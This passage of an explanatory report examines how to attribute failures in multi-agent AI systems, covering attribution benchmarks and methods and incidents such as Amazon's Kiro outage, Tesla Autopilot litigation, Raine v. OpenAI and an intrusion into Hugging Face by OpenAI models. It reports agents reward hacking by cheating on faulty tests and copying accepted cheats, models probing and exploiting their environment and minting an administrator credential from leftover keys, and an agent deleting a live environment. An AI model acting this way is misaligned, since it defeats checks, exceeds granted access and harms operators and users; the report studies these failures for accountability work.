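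Near misses were more common, and all-at-once scored 43% on the Magentic-One logs when any answer within five steps of the label counted as correct. The methods were also better at finding patterns across failures than at explaining single ones. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often.

### The October 2026 scores

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several recent models on Who&When without any special method. On the Magentic-One traces, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 68% and 36%. On the shorter traces from algorithm-built teams, Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of cases and the right step in 51%, while Terra scored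 65% and 52%.

These percentages come from a small number of cases. Every score on the Magentic-One traces is a multiple of 1/28, and every score on the others is a multiple of 1/63. Opus 5's 82.14%, for example, is 23 out of 28. It cannot come from all 58 Magentic-One traces, because 47 correct answers would give 81.0% and 48 would give 82.8%. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on part of the benchmark, so they presumably kept about half of it for testing.

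With 28 traces, the 95% confidence interval for the agent score is about 64% to 92% for Opus 5 and 49% to 82% for Terra. Opus 5 identified the right agent in four more traces than Terra, and the two identified the right step equally often. The older Opus 4.8 identified the right step in one more trace than Opus 5. These differences are too small to show which model is best.

Models' step scores have improved. The interval for Opus 5 runs from 21% to 54%, and even the low end is above the 12% that Zhang, Yin and colleagues reached on the Magentic-One logs by combining two of their methods. Part of the gain could come from memorization, because the labels have been public since 2025 and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

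The gap between Opus 5's accuracy on agents and on steps is also too large to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues counted the agent as correct if the right agent had acted at the step the model named, so whenever the step was correct, the agent was too. Opus 5 got both right in 10 traces, only the agent right in 13, and both wrong in 5.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. They fed traces to seven small open models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step from a weighted sum of those numbers. The probe picks the step with the highest score.

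For every model, the probe found the right step more often than the model did under any of three prompting methods, a difference the study calls a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. On the Magentic-One traces, the probes scored 18% to 29%, while the models' best answers scored 4% to 18%. On the shorter traces, the probes scored 37% to 48% and the answers 11% to 24%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the probes were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. Training on labels helps a great deal even without a language model. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranking program on little more than how often words and fragments of words appear in each step. On 126 Who&When failures, apparently from the same algorithm-built teams, the program ranked the right step first 37% of the time, about as often as the weakest probes.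 Some of what the probes detected may therefore be regularities in how these teams fail, rather than information the model had computed about a particular run.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the models hold usable information. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use, that tended to focus on the failing step. They then strengthened the link between these heads and the ones that produce the answer. This raised the models' own step scores in most cases, to between 22% and 38% on the shorter traces. The researchers still needed labelled failures to choose the heads.

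A provider could run a small open model over a trace within an hour, even if its agent uses a closed model. But the provider would need dozens of labelled failures, preferably from its own system, to train the probe, and few providers will have these when an accident happens.

### Following the error, or checking every step

Other researchers have tried to improve the answers by giving the model a more careful procedure. The method by Liao and colleagues follows the error through the trace:

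1. Find the step at which the failure became visible.
2. Work out which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Trace backwards from the visible failure to everything that fed into it.
4. Read those steps in order, marking where an error enters, where an agent passes it on or changes it, and where an agent corrects it.
5. Look separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an action without progress.
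6. Choose up to four suspects and ask, for each, whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

In the warehouse trace, the error enters at step 2, passes through steps 3 and 4, and becomes visible when the forklift enters the aisle. The checker's approval at step 5 is harder to classify. The method treats a later faulty step as only passing the error along unless that step adds a new error or makes "a consequential control decision", and approving an unsafe schedule is arguably such a decision. The final choice therefore depends on rules about responsibility that the researchers wrote in advance.

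With GPT-4o, this method named the right agent in 74% of the Magentic-One traces and the right step in 33%. The all-at-once method, also with GPT-4o, scored 48% and 5% in the same comparison. On the shorter traces, the new method scored 67% and 50%. It found the right step in two more of the 58 Magentic-One traces than the previous best method for finding steps, a lead of 3.45 percentage points. Opus 5 did about as well in October without any procedure, although on fewer traces.

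In the last stage, the model judges what would have happened if a step had been different, without rerunning anything, so the procedure produces a structured opinion rather than a test result.

Barke and colleagues instead check each step against constraints. A language model writes the constraints from the tools' specifications, the organisation's policies if it has any, and the trace so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must then be true. In one example, a shopping assistant reported 11 available T-shirt options, and a constraint check found a mismatch by recounting them from the tool's output. Ordinary code can test a constraint like this, while a language model has to judge vaguer ones. A second model then reads the list of violations and picks the first violation that is enough to explain the failure.

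With GPT-5, the best settings raised step accuracy from 30% to 43% on retail customer-service tasks and from 33% to 36% on Magentic-One traces. On incident reports from a cloud service, accuracy rose from 80% to about 82%, but half of those traces had three steps or fewer.

The constraints can mislead the second model. In the run with the missing PDF, the violations pointed to the blocked action at step 51 instead of the false assumption that led to it. In another run, a database query failed because of a connection fault, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written the query.

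For the warehouse, an engineer could write two useful constraints by hand. The aisle number in a command to close an alert must match the number in the alert, and the checker must not approve a route through an aisle that the floor status lists as obstructed. Step 2 violates one and step 5 violates the other. Anyone can verify both violations from the log, but choosing which was decisive still requires a definition of "decisive".

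In the first hours, accuracy is a bigger problem than speed or cost. Both approaches are fast enough for a legal deadline. A cheaper version of the constraint method cost about 18 US cents per trace, and the human annotators needed only 20 to 24 minutes for a typical one.

### Longer traces and natural failures

Failure traces in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, compared with 29 for the Magentic-One traces in the October test. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected its 1,140 failures from agents doing software, travel-planning, web and other tasks, and people labelled all of them. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the right step in 13% of cases. The researchers' own method, which also checks whether an agent inherited its error from an earlier instruction, found it in 24% and named the right role in 51%.

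That 51% is only 11 percentage points better than always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task, which would score 40%. Stronger models might do better on these traces, but high scores on short traces don't guarantee that they will.

| Study | Traces | Method | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 58 from Magentic-One | GPT-4o, all-at-once | 53–55% | 4–5% |
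| Zheng and colleagues | 28, apparently from the same set | Opus 5, plain prompt | 82% | 36% |
| Liao and colleagues | The same 58 | GPT-4o, following the error | 74% | 33% |
| Barke and colleagues | 44 from Magentic-One, relabelled | GPT-5, constraints | 71% | 36% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 long traces | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new method | 51% | 24% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 294 of the long traces | Agreement between two human annotators | 66% | 40% |

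The last row suggests a limit on what anyone can expect, because two trained people who read the same long trace chose the same step only 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of comparisons. Experts later resolved the disagreements, so the final labels should be better than one person's opinion. But a provider's engineer working alone at 06:00 has only their own opinion, as a single annotator does.

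Much higher figures usually come from artificial failures. The ranking program by Duan and colleagues found the right step in 91% of cases when researchers had planted an error in an otherwise normal run, but in 27% of natural failures from TraceElephant. On planted errors in agent systems it had not trained on, it found the right step in 49% of cases, no better than always choosing the last step. A company buying such a tool should ask whether the advertised accuracy was measured on natural failures and on agents like its own.

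A shortlist of likely steps is a more realistic aim. On the 126 Who&When failures, the program's top three included the right step in 78% of cases. But those traces average about nine steps, so three guesses cover about a third of the trace, and a simple keyword search included the right step in 66% of cases.

### Failures that no single step explains

All of these scores are based on one correct answer per failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid answers, and that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one. In the warehouse trace, "step 5" would be wrong under the Who&When definition, although many safety engineers would agree with that answer.

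When no single correction would have prevented the failure, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This definition works when failure comes in degrees, as when a report contains two wrong figures instead of six, but it is harder to apply to an injury that either happens or doesn't.

Tracing a failure is harder when agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

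Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

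Suppose a team like this delivers faulty code that causes an accident, and the trace shows that most of its sixteen agents cheated. The first cheat may not be the decisive step, even if the others copied it, because a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. If each of the other fifteen had a one-in-three chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one would have done so is over 99%. The true figure is probably lower, because agents facing the same problem are unlikely to be that independent. Still, removing the first cheat might well have changed nothing, as in the example of the two programs that flood the tank.

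Vaid traced the early cheating to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence explains the failure better than any agent's decision does, but it is not a step in the trace. Vaid could find this explanation only by running many agents with and without the sentence, because within a single trace, the agents that cheated and the agents that didn't had all read it.

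The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A provider can check whether its own agents copy one another instead of assuming that they do.

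In the warehouse, the check would start with anything the agents share. Suppose the alert agent can read a log of earlier closures, and on Monday one copy of the agent closed an alert without looking at the floor status. If that alert was logged as "resolved" and nobody objected, later copies may have started to skip the floor status too, and the closure at 02:10 on Tuesday would be one of many. The provider could compare how often the agent skipped the floor status before and after Monday's entry. If the rate jumped, the finding should mention the shared log as well as the step, because correcting only Tuesday's error would leave the same log in place for Wednesday.

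### Naming a component or a step

A provider with a deadline that morning can often justify naming a component. Opus 5 identified the right agent in about four out of five Magentic-One traces and two out of three of the shorter traces. On the much longer traces in LongRCA Bench, two people agreed on the role two times out of three. These rates are reasonable for a provisional finding with a stated confidence. A wrong answer is also fairly easy to correct if the provider preserves the records of every component, including the components it doesn't suspect.

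On the evidence so far, a model that reads a trace of realistic length and names one step as the source of the failure is more likely to be wrong than right. A precise answer such as "step 2" also sounds more certain than "the alert agent", so readers may trust it more although they have less reason to. If the only support for a step is that a model or a tired engineer picked it, the provider should leave it out of the finding or list it as one of several candidates.

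Which component caused the accident depends on how "cause" is defined. The six steps could reasonably be read as showing that the alert agent caused it or that the checker did. The provider can avoid choosing by writing that the alert agent probably introduced the error and the checker failed to stop it. This is also more useful to other customers, who may use the same checker with a different alert agent.

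If the provider has other customers' traces, it can also check which component fails most often. The methods from 2025 correctly identified that component for Magentic-One, even though they got most individual steps wrong. The component may not have failed this time, but it is sensible to switch it off first.

The provider can name a step as the source of an error when the evidence can be checked without interpreting the whole trace. If the alert was for aisle 14 and the command that closed it listed aisle 41, a regulator can confirm the error at step 2 by comparing the two numbers. Whether that error caused the injury still depends on how the routing program treats open alerts.

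## Separating the AI system's part from that of people and other software

An agent's trace covers only what the software did. In the warehouse, the trace ends when the planner sends its schedule to the night supervisor, but the accident also depended on an approval and a forklift with a broken sensor.

People, AI systems and other machines tend to cause harm together in a few ways. For each, the table gives a question that separates their contributions, along with the record most likely to contain the answer.

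| Pattern | Question | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the system's output | Could a careful reader have seen the problem on the screen in front of them? | The screen as it looked at the time; how long approvals usually take; past rejections |
| A person misuses the system | What did the system add to what the person asked for, and had the provider foreseen this use? | Complete prompts and outputs; the provider's risk assessment and earlier complaints |
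| An attacker steers the system | Which text did the system obey, and who wrote it? | Everything the model read, with its origin; access logs |
| Permissions are too wide | Would a narrower role have blocked the action, and did anyone ask for that action? | Role settings on the day; the agent's requests for authorisation and the replies |
| Another component fails at the same time | Would the harm have happened with that component working? Would it have happened with the component broken and the AI system acting differently? | Fault history; a bench test of the component |

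The last row has two questions because a single comparison can test only one cause. Sometimes the harm can be divided between causes. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her, so each vehicle caused some of her injuries.

An attacker's involvement does not remove the provider's part in a harm. Exploiting the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant would have required someone to write a malicious email and the assistant to follow the instructions in it.

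### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, failed for 13 hours in one of 39 regions. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem. The public heard about an AI system's part two months later, from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

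Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

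Both sides therefore agree that the role was too wide. That explains why the deletion was possible, but if Kiro asks before acting, it doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. The engineer may have switched the requests off or approved the deletion without thinking it through, or Kiro may not have asked. Amazon did not say which in its public reply, but the session log should show what happened.

The two sides also disagreed about which part of Amazon had a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

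*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (OECD, 2026) attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro, the opposite of Amazon's label. This entry in the OECD's incident monitor is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official views. The public evidence doesn't establish a malfunction either, because deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair one, and nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineer had asked for.

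### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

In the first days, the police had McGee's admission that he had looked away, which seemed to explain the crash. But the car had sent Tesla a recording of the crash within minutes. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have this data, but an expert they had hired recovered a copy from the car's computer. The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A company that finds no data in the first hours should therefore write "we have not found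 any" and name the servers it searched.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla has to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

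CBT News reports that Tesla maintains McGee alone was at fault and the car was not defective. Tesla also points out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for, and that its marketing led drivers to trust the system too much. Both accounts of the driver's conduct could be true, and nobody disputes that he contributed.

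The 33% is a share of fault, and the shares must add up to 100%. It does not mean that Autopilot was a third of the cause, or that there was a one-in-three chance that it mattered. An investigator who uses this format in a provisional finding would have to lower one party's figure whenever another's rose, even without new evidence about the first.

Pedal data can sometimes quickly distinguish a driver's part in a crash from the system's. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that this "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This finding nearly rules out Autopilot as the reason for the car's speed, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

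### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 had no human attacker. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. It later corrected their duration to about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside its own infrastructure. An assessor asking which safeguards were active needs to know which of these periods applies.

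OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to its models on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Until then, an outsider would reasonably have looked for a human attacker.

OpenAI's investigation had separated more of the causes by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two models took part while trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, and an unreleased research model was the main driver. OpenAI also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. People contributed by setting the task and building the test environment, and the models reached the internet through a software dependency that the environment allowed.

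Role settings may not show everything an agent can do. In a separate test, another of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An investigator who read only the list of permissions would have missed this.

It is still uncertain how much the training mattered. The public dispute has been about the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, objected. California probably decided this because SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,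 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. By then nobody doubted that AI systems had contributed to the intrusion, but that did not make it reportable under SB 53.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. After his death, his parents found long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide on his phone, and they sued OpenAI that August.

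They allege that the chatbot became his main confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms. It attributed the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to misuse and to unforeseeable or improper use. The case was in litigation in March 2026, according to Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026).

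In a death like this, removing any one reply from months of conversation would probably have changed nothing, but the replies together may have changed a great deal. The but-for test still works if the investigator applies it to the chatbot's whole course of conduct and asks whether the person would have died when they did if it had consistently refused to discuss the subject and ended such conversations, though nobody can rerun the conversations to find out. The English test of material contribution fits better, but courts developed it for lung disease caused by dust, where more exposure means more disease.

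An investigator can at least check whether the user's messages or the chatbot's replies changed first. If the user's messages grew darker and the replies followed, the chatbot may have failed to interrupt something already under way. If the replies introduced ideas that the user then took up, its part was larger. The investigator needs the complete dated history, the model version behind each reply and every safety flag, because a selection of the worst messages or a count of helpline referrals can't show the order. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so it also matters how far into the conversation a reply came.

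In the first days, the family has the young man's conversations with the system, stored on the phone, and the company may not know that anyone has died. If the family contacts the company, it can quickly establish that he had used its system and which safeguards were triggered. It is unlikely to know within hours, or perhaps ever, whether he would otherwise have lived.

### Do "user error" and "AI error" exclude each other?

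Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error, not AI error," which treats the two as alternatives. But the same agent's attempt at the deletion would have failed if the engineer's permissions had been narrower. And even with the permissions unchanged, an agent that chose a less destructive repair would not have attempted the deletion. If both statements are true, the engineer's permissions and the agent's choice were each necessary for the outage.

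Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo concedes this but replies that a person didn't make the error. Amazon's argument shows only that an outage was possible without Kiro, not that one would have happened that day. Gizmodo's reply therefore holds unless the engineer was about to delete the same environment without Kiro, and Amazon has offered no evidence of that.

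Amazon's claim that the outage was "not AI error" may still be true, because an error is a departure from some standard and Kiro may have done exactly what Amazon designed it to do. But Amazon also wrote that the outage was the result of user error and "not AI". This is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that Kiro didn't contribute to the outage, not just that it didn't malfunction.

In March 2026, Amazon described one outage of its retail site in which at least four things went wrong: an internal wiki was outdated, an AI tool inferred inaccurate advice from it, an engineer caused the outage by following that advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was "unrelated to AI". With good advice, the engineer would presumably have done something else. This is indirect causation of the kind described in the European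 Commission's draft guidance.

The labels exclude each other if one of the errors made no difference. If a user orders an agent to delete a database and the agent does exactly that, the user made the only error, although the agent was still part of how the deletion happened. In other cases, "user error" is a reason to look at both the user and whatever led the user to make the error.

### How people assign causality and blame

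Two experiments measured how ordinary people divide responsibility between humans and AI systems. These judgements matter because juries, journalists and internal reviewers use much the same intuitions.

Carro and Lagnado recruited 689 people in the UK and US for five online studies. Participants read an invented story in which someone loses money because of hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss. The table gives the average ratings.

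| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a person to hack accounts, and the person does | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |
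| As in the second row, but with the AI described as two parts | 25 | Language model 69, tool that acts 78 |

Participants generally gave the higher causal rating to whoever chose the hacking, but they rated a human higher than an AI for the same choice (93 against 80). In another study, the story also included a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, and the user's rating fell.

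The last row is the most awkward for anyone who writes findings, because describing the software in more detail seems to make the human look less important. The user did the same thing as in the second row, but readers rated the user half as high when the story mentioned two AI components instead of one. The two groups were different people reading slightly different stories, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

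Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party, which is close to a but-for question. The favouritism often disappeared in these estimates. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI consisted of a model and a tool, people put the chance of the loss at about 20% without the user, 21% without the model and 19% without the tool. The same people rated the user's causality at 89 and the two components' at 52 and 57. People apparently consider intention and norms when asked how much a party caused a loss, and do so less when asked whether the loss would have happened anyway.

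Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame people place on an AI system, which cannot be sued. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four fictional cases. In one case, an AI agent deletes business data from a badly managed server. Participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, then divided it again after the researchers told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault.

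About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case, making 97 such judgements in total. If the deployer ought to answer for its system, all of that fault should have moved to the deployer when the AI was removed as an option. In 71 of the 97 judgements (73%), some of it went to the victim or the user instead. On the same facts, one participant who had given the AI 15% raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

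The 73% figure depends on a view about who should be held responsible, because it counts as shifting blame even when someone only scales up the remaining shares in proportion. Measured against proportional scaling, the figure is 26 of 95, or 27%. Some of the movement may also just be people changing their minds, since no control group answered twice with the AI still an option. In two of the four cases, the researchers had written a deployer that did nothing to cause the harm, which would be a good reason not to blame it, but 72 of the 97 judgements came from the other two cases.

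In a third round, some participants were told of a rule under which a small change in shares of fault would greatly change who paid. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not been told. Those who crossed it and gave a reason mostly made a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the level that triggered the rule, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case.

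### An assessor on one party's payroll

Neither experiment tested people who work for one of the parties. The mock jurors had nothing to gain and mostly held to their first answer, but an employee may have a job or a product to protect. Amazon both sold the agent and employed the engineer, so it would bear the loss under either label, but "user error" kept the blame off its product.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report about an internal document for an Amazon meeting on the retail outages. The document at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the report. The deletion may have been a legitimate correction, since Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An outsider can't tell, and in a year Amazon's own staff may not be able to either.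 An assessor can prevent this uncertainty by saving the first version and noting the new evidence behind each change. Reading the reasons alone is a weak check, because the mock jurors who crossed the line gave reasons that sounded factual.

The assessor should also answer the but-for question before anyone discusses shares of blame, and should describe people and software in equal detail. If a warehouse employee lists three agents and a routing program but mentions only "the supervisor", the supervisor looks less important. The provider's employee would create the opposite impression by writing only "the tool" but reporting that the supervisor skipped the training, ignored the manual and approved the schedule in two seconds.

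Naming an organisation alongside each thing the AI system did also helps. A reader told only that "the agent closed the alert" doesn't know whom to blame, and may partly blame the injured worker. "The agent closed the alert, and the provider had configured it so that it could do this without asking anyone" at least tells the reader who could change the configuration.

### The supervisor's approval

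The supervisor approved the schedule without reading it. The approval and the failure to read are separate possible causes. If the software sends out schedules only after approval, the approval was necessary for the new schedule to reach the forklift. The failure to read was necessary only if the supervisor would have stopped the schedule after reading it.

Whether the supervisor could have caught the problem depends on what the approval screen showed. The supervisor may never have seen the floor status that the checker received. If the screen listed only vehicles and routes, an attentive supervisor would have seen an ordinary schedule and approved it. If the screen showed the obstruction in red, reading it would probably have saved the worker.

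The warehouse can test in a day whether the failure to read the schedule was a likely cause of the accident. It can mix the schedule into a batch of ordinary ones, show them on the same screen to ten supervisors at other sites who have not heard about the accident, and count how many reject the schedule. If none do, the failure to read is no longer a likely cause, though up to about one in four careful readers could still reject the schedule. If eight do, the failure to read was a likely cause, and the agents' mistakes remain causes as well.

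Workload also matters. If the software issues 120 schedules in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take six hours, on top of a night supervisor's other work. Whoever set that workload contributed to the unread approval, and the provider could hardly call the error "unexpected" under the Commission's draft.

The alert agent could close a safety alert without asking anyone, so its permissions were probably too wide. The sensor had also failed. Nothing yet suggests misuse or an attacker, but someone should read the original text of the alert before ruling out an attack.

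On the second morning, a fair finding might be: "The agents' errors and the faulty sensor each probably contributed. The supervisor approved the schedule without reading it, and we do not yet know whether the screen showed the obstruction." To help settle that question, someone should save a copy of the screen before the provider changes it.

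## Checking whether other assessors would reach the same finding

The finding from the second morning is still one person's reading of the evidence, and a colleague might blame only the sensor. Before it reports, the company should check whether another assessor would reach the same finding. It can borrow methods from people who catalogue AI incidents, some of whom have measured how often two of them agree.

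### One accident, several classifications

On 5 December 2018, fumes from a can of bear repellent sickened workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Fortune (2018) reported that day that the first emergency call came at 8:50 a.m. and staff were back at work by about 10:30. Amazon confirmed only that a "damaged aerosol can" had released the fumes. The town's spokespeople first said the can had fallen off a shelf, but officials later blamed a robot, according to Vice's *24 Amazon Workers Hospitalized After Robot Punctures Bear Spray in Warehouse*.

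Catalogues of AI incidents have different criteria for including an event like this. The AI Incident Database requires only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone counts as near harm. The OECD's monitor uses a stricter definition, under which an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to harm. If the robot had only dented the can, the AI Incident Database could still have listed the event, but the OECD would have called it a hazard at most.

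A third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, covers automation as well as AI. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. This definition therefore excludes accidents that companies keep secret.

Researchers also add labels to incidents already in a database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a taxonomy that separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark each of these labels as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant text from the reports and write down their reasoning, so that a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the label.

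In the table, "would" marks an application of the published definition. The other entries are classifications that somebody actually made.

| Catalogue or taxonomy | What it records | The bear-repellent accident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm with an AI system implicated | Included |
| OECD monitor | Harm that an AI system directly or indirectly led to | Would count only if the robot was an AI system |
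| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Would count |
| An earlier CSET taxonomy | The system and the nature of the problem | "Unknown/unclear" for the problem, the physical system and its autonomy |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Tangible or intangible harm | Would be tangible |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Technical cause, "known" or "potential" | Would have a "potential" cause at most |
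| Allmendinger and colleagues | Main type of risk | "Lack of capability or robustness" |

The "unclear" labels appear in the accident's entry in the AI Incident Database. The last row comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compared 9,001 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. Its label is based on the statement that "an automated machine" punctured the can. That statement does not show that the machine inferred anything from its input, as an AI system must, so the earlier CSET label, "unclear", is safer.

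According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote about the database, 214 of its more than 750 incidents had labels from the CSET harm taxonomy and 188 from Goals, Methods and Failures.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders each read 100 incidents and decide whether an AI system contributed.

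| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 70 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 10 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 reports. But each of them says "yes" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they never read the reports. If each answered at random at that rate, both would say "yes" in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "no" in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 68%.

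Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

The coders' agreement exceeded chance by 12 percentage points out of a possible 32, a ratio of about 0.38. Even with 100 incidents, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.62.

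Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the coders had agreed on 40 "yes" and 40 "no" cases and disagreed on the other 20, with each coder saying "yes" to half of those, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. Nearly every record in an incident database involves AI, so two competent coders judging whether AI was involved can agree almost every time and still get a low kappa.

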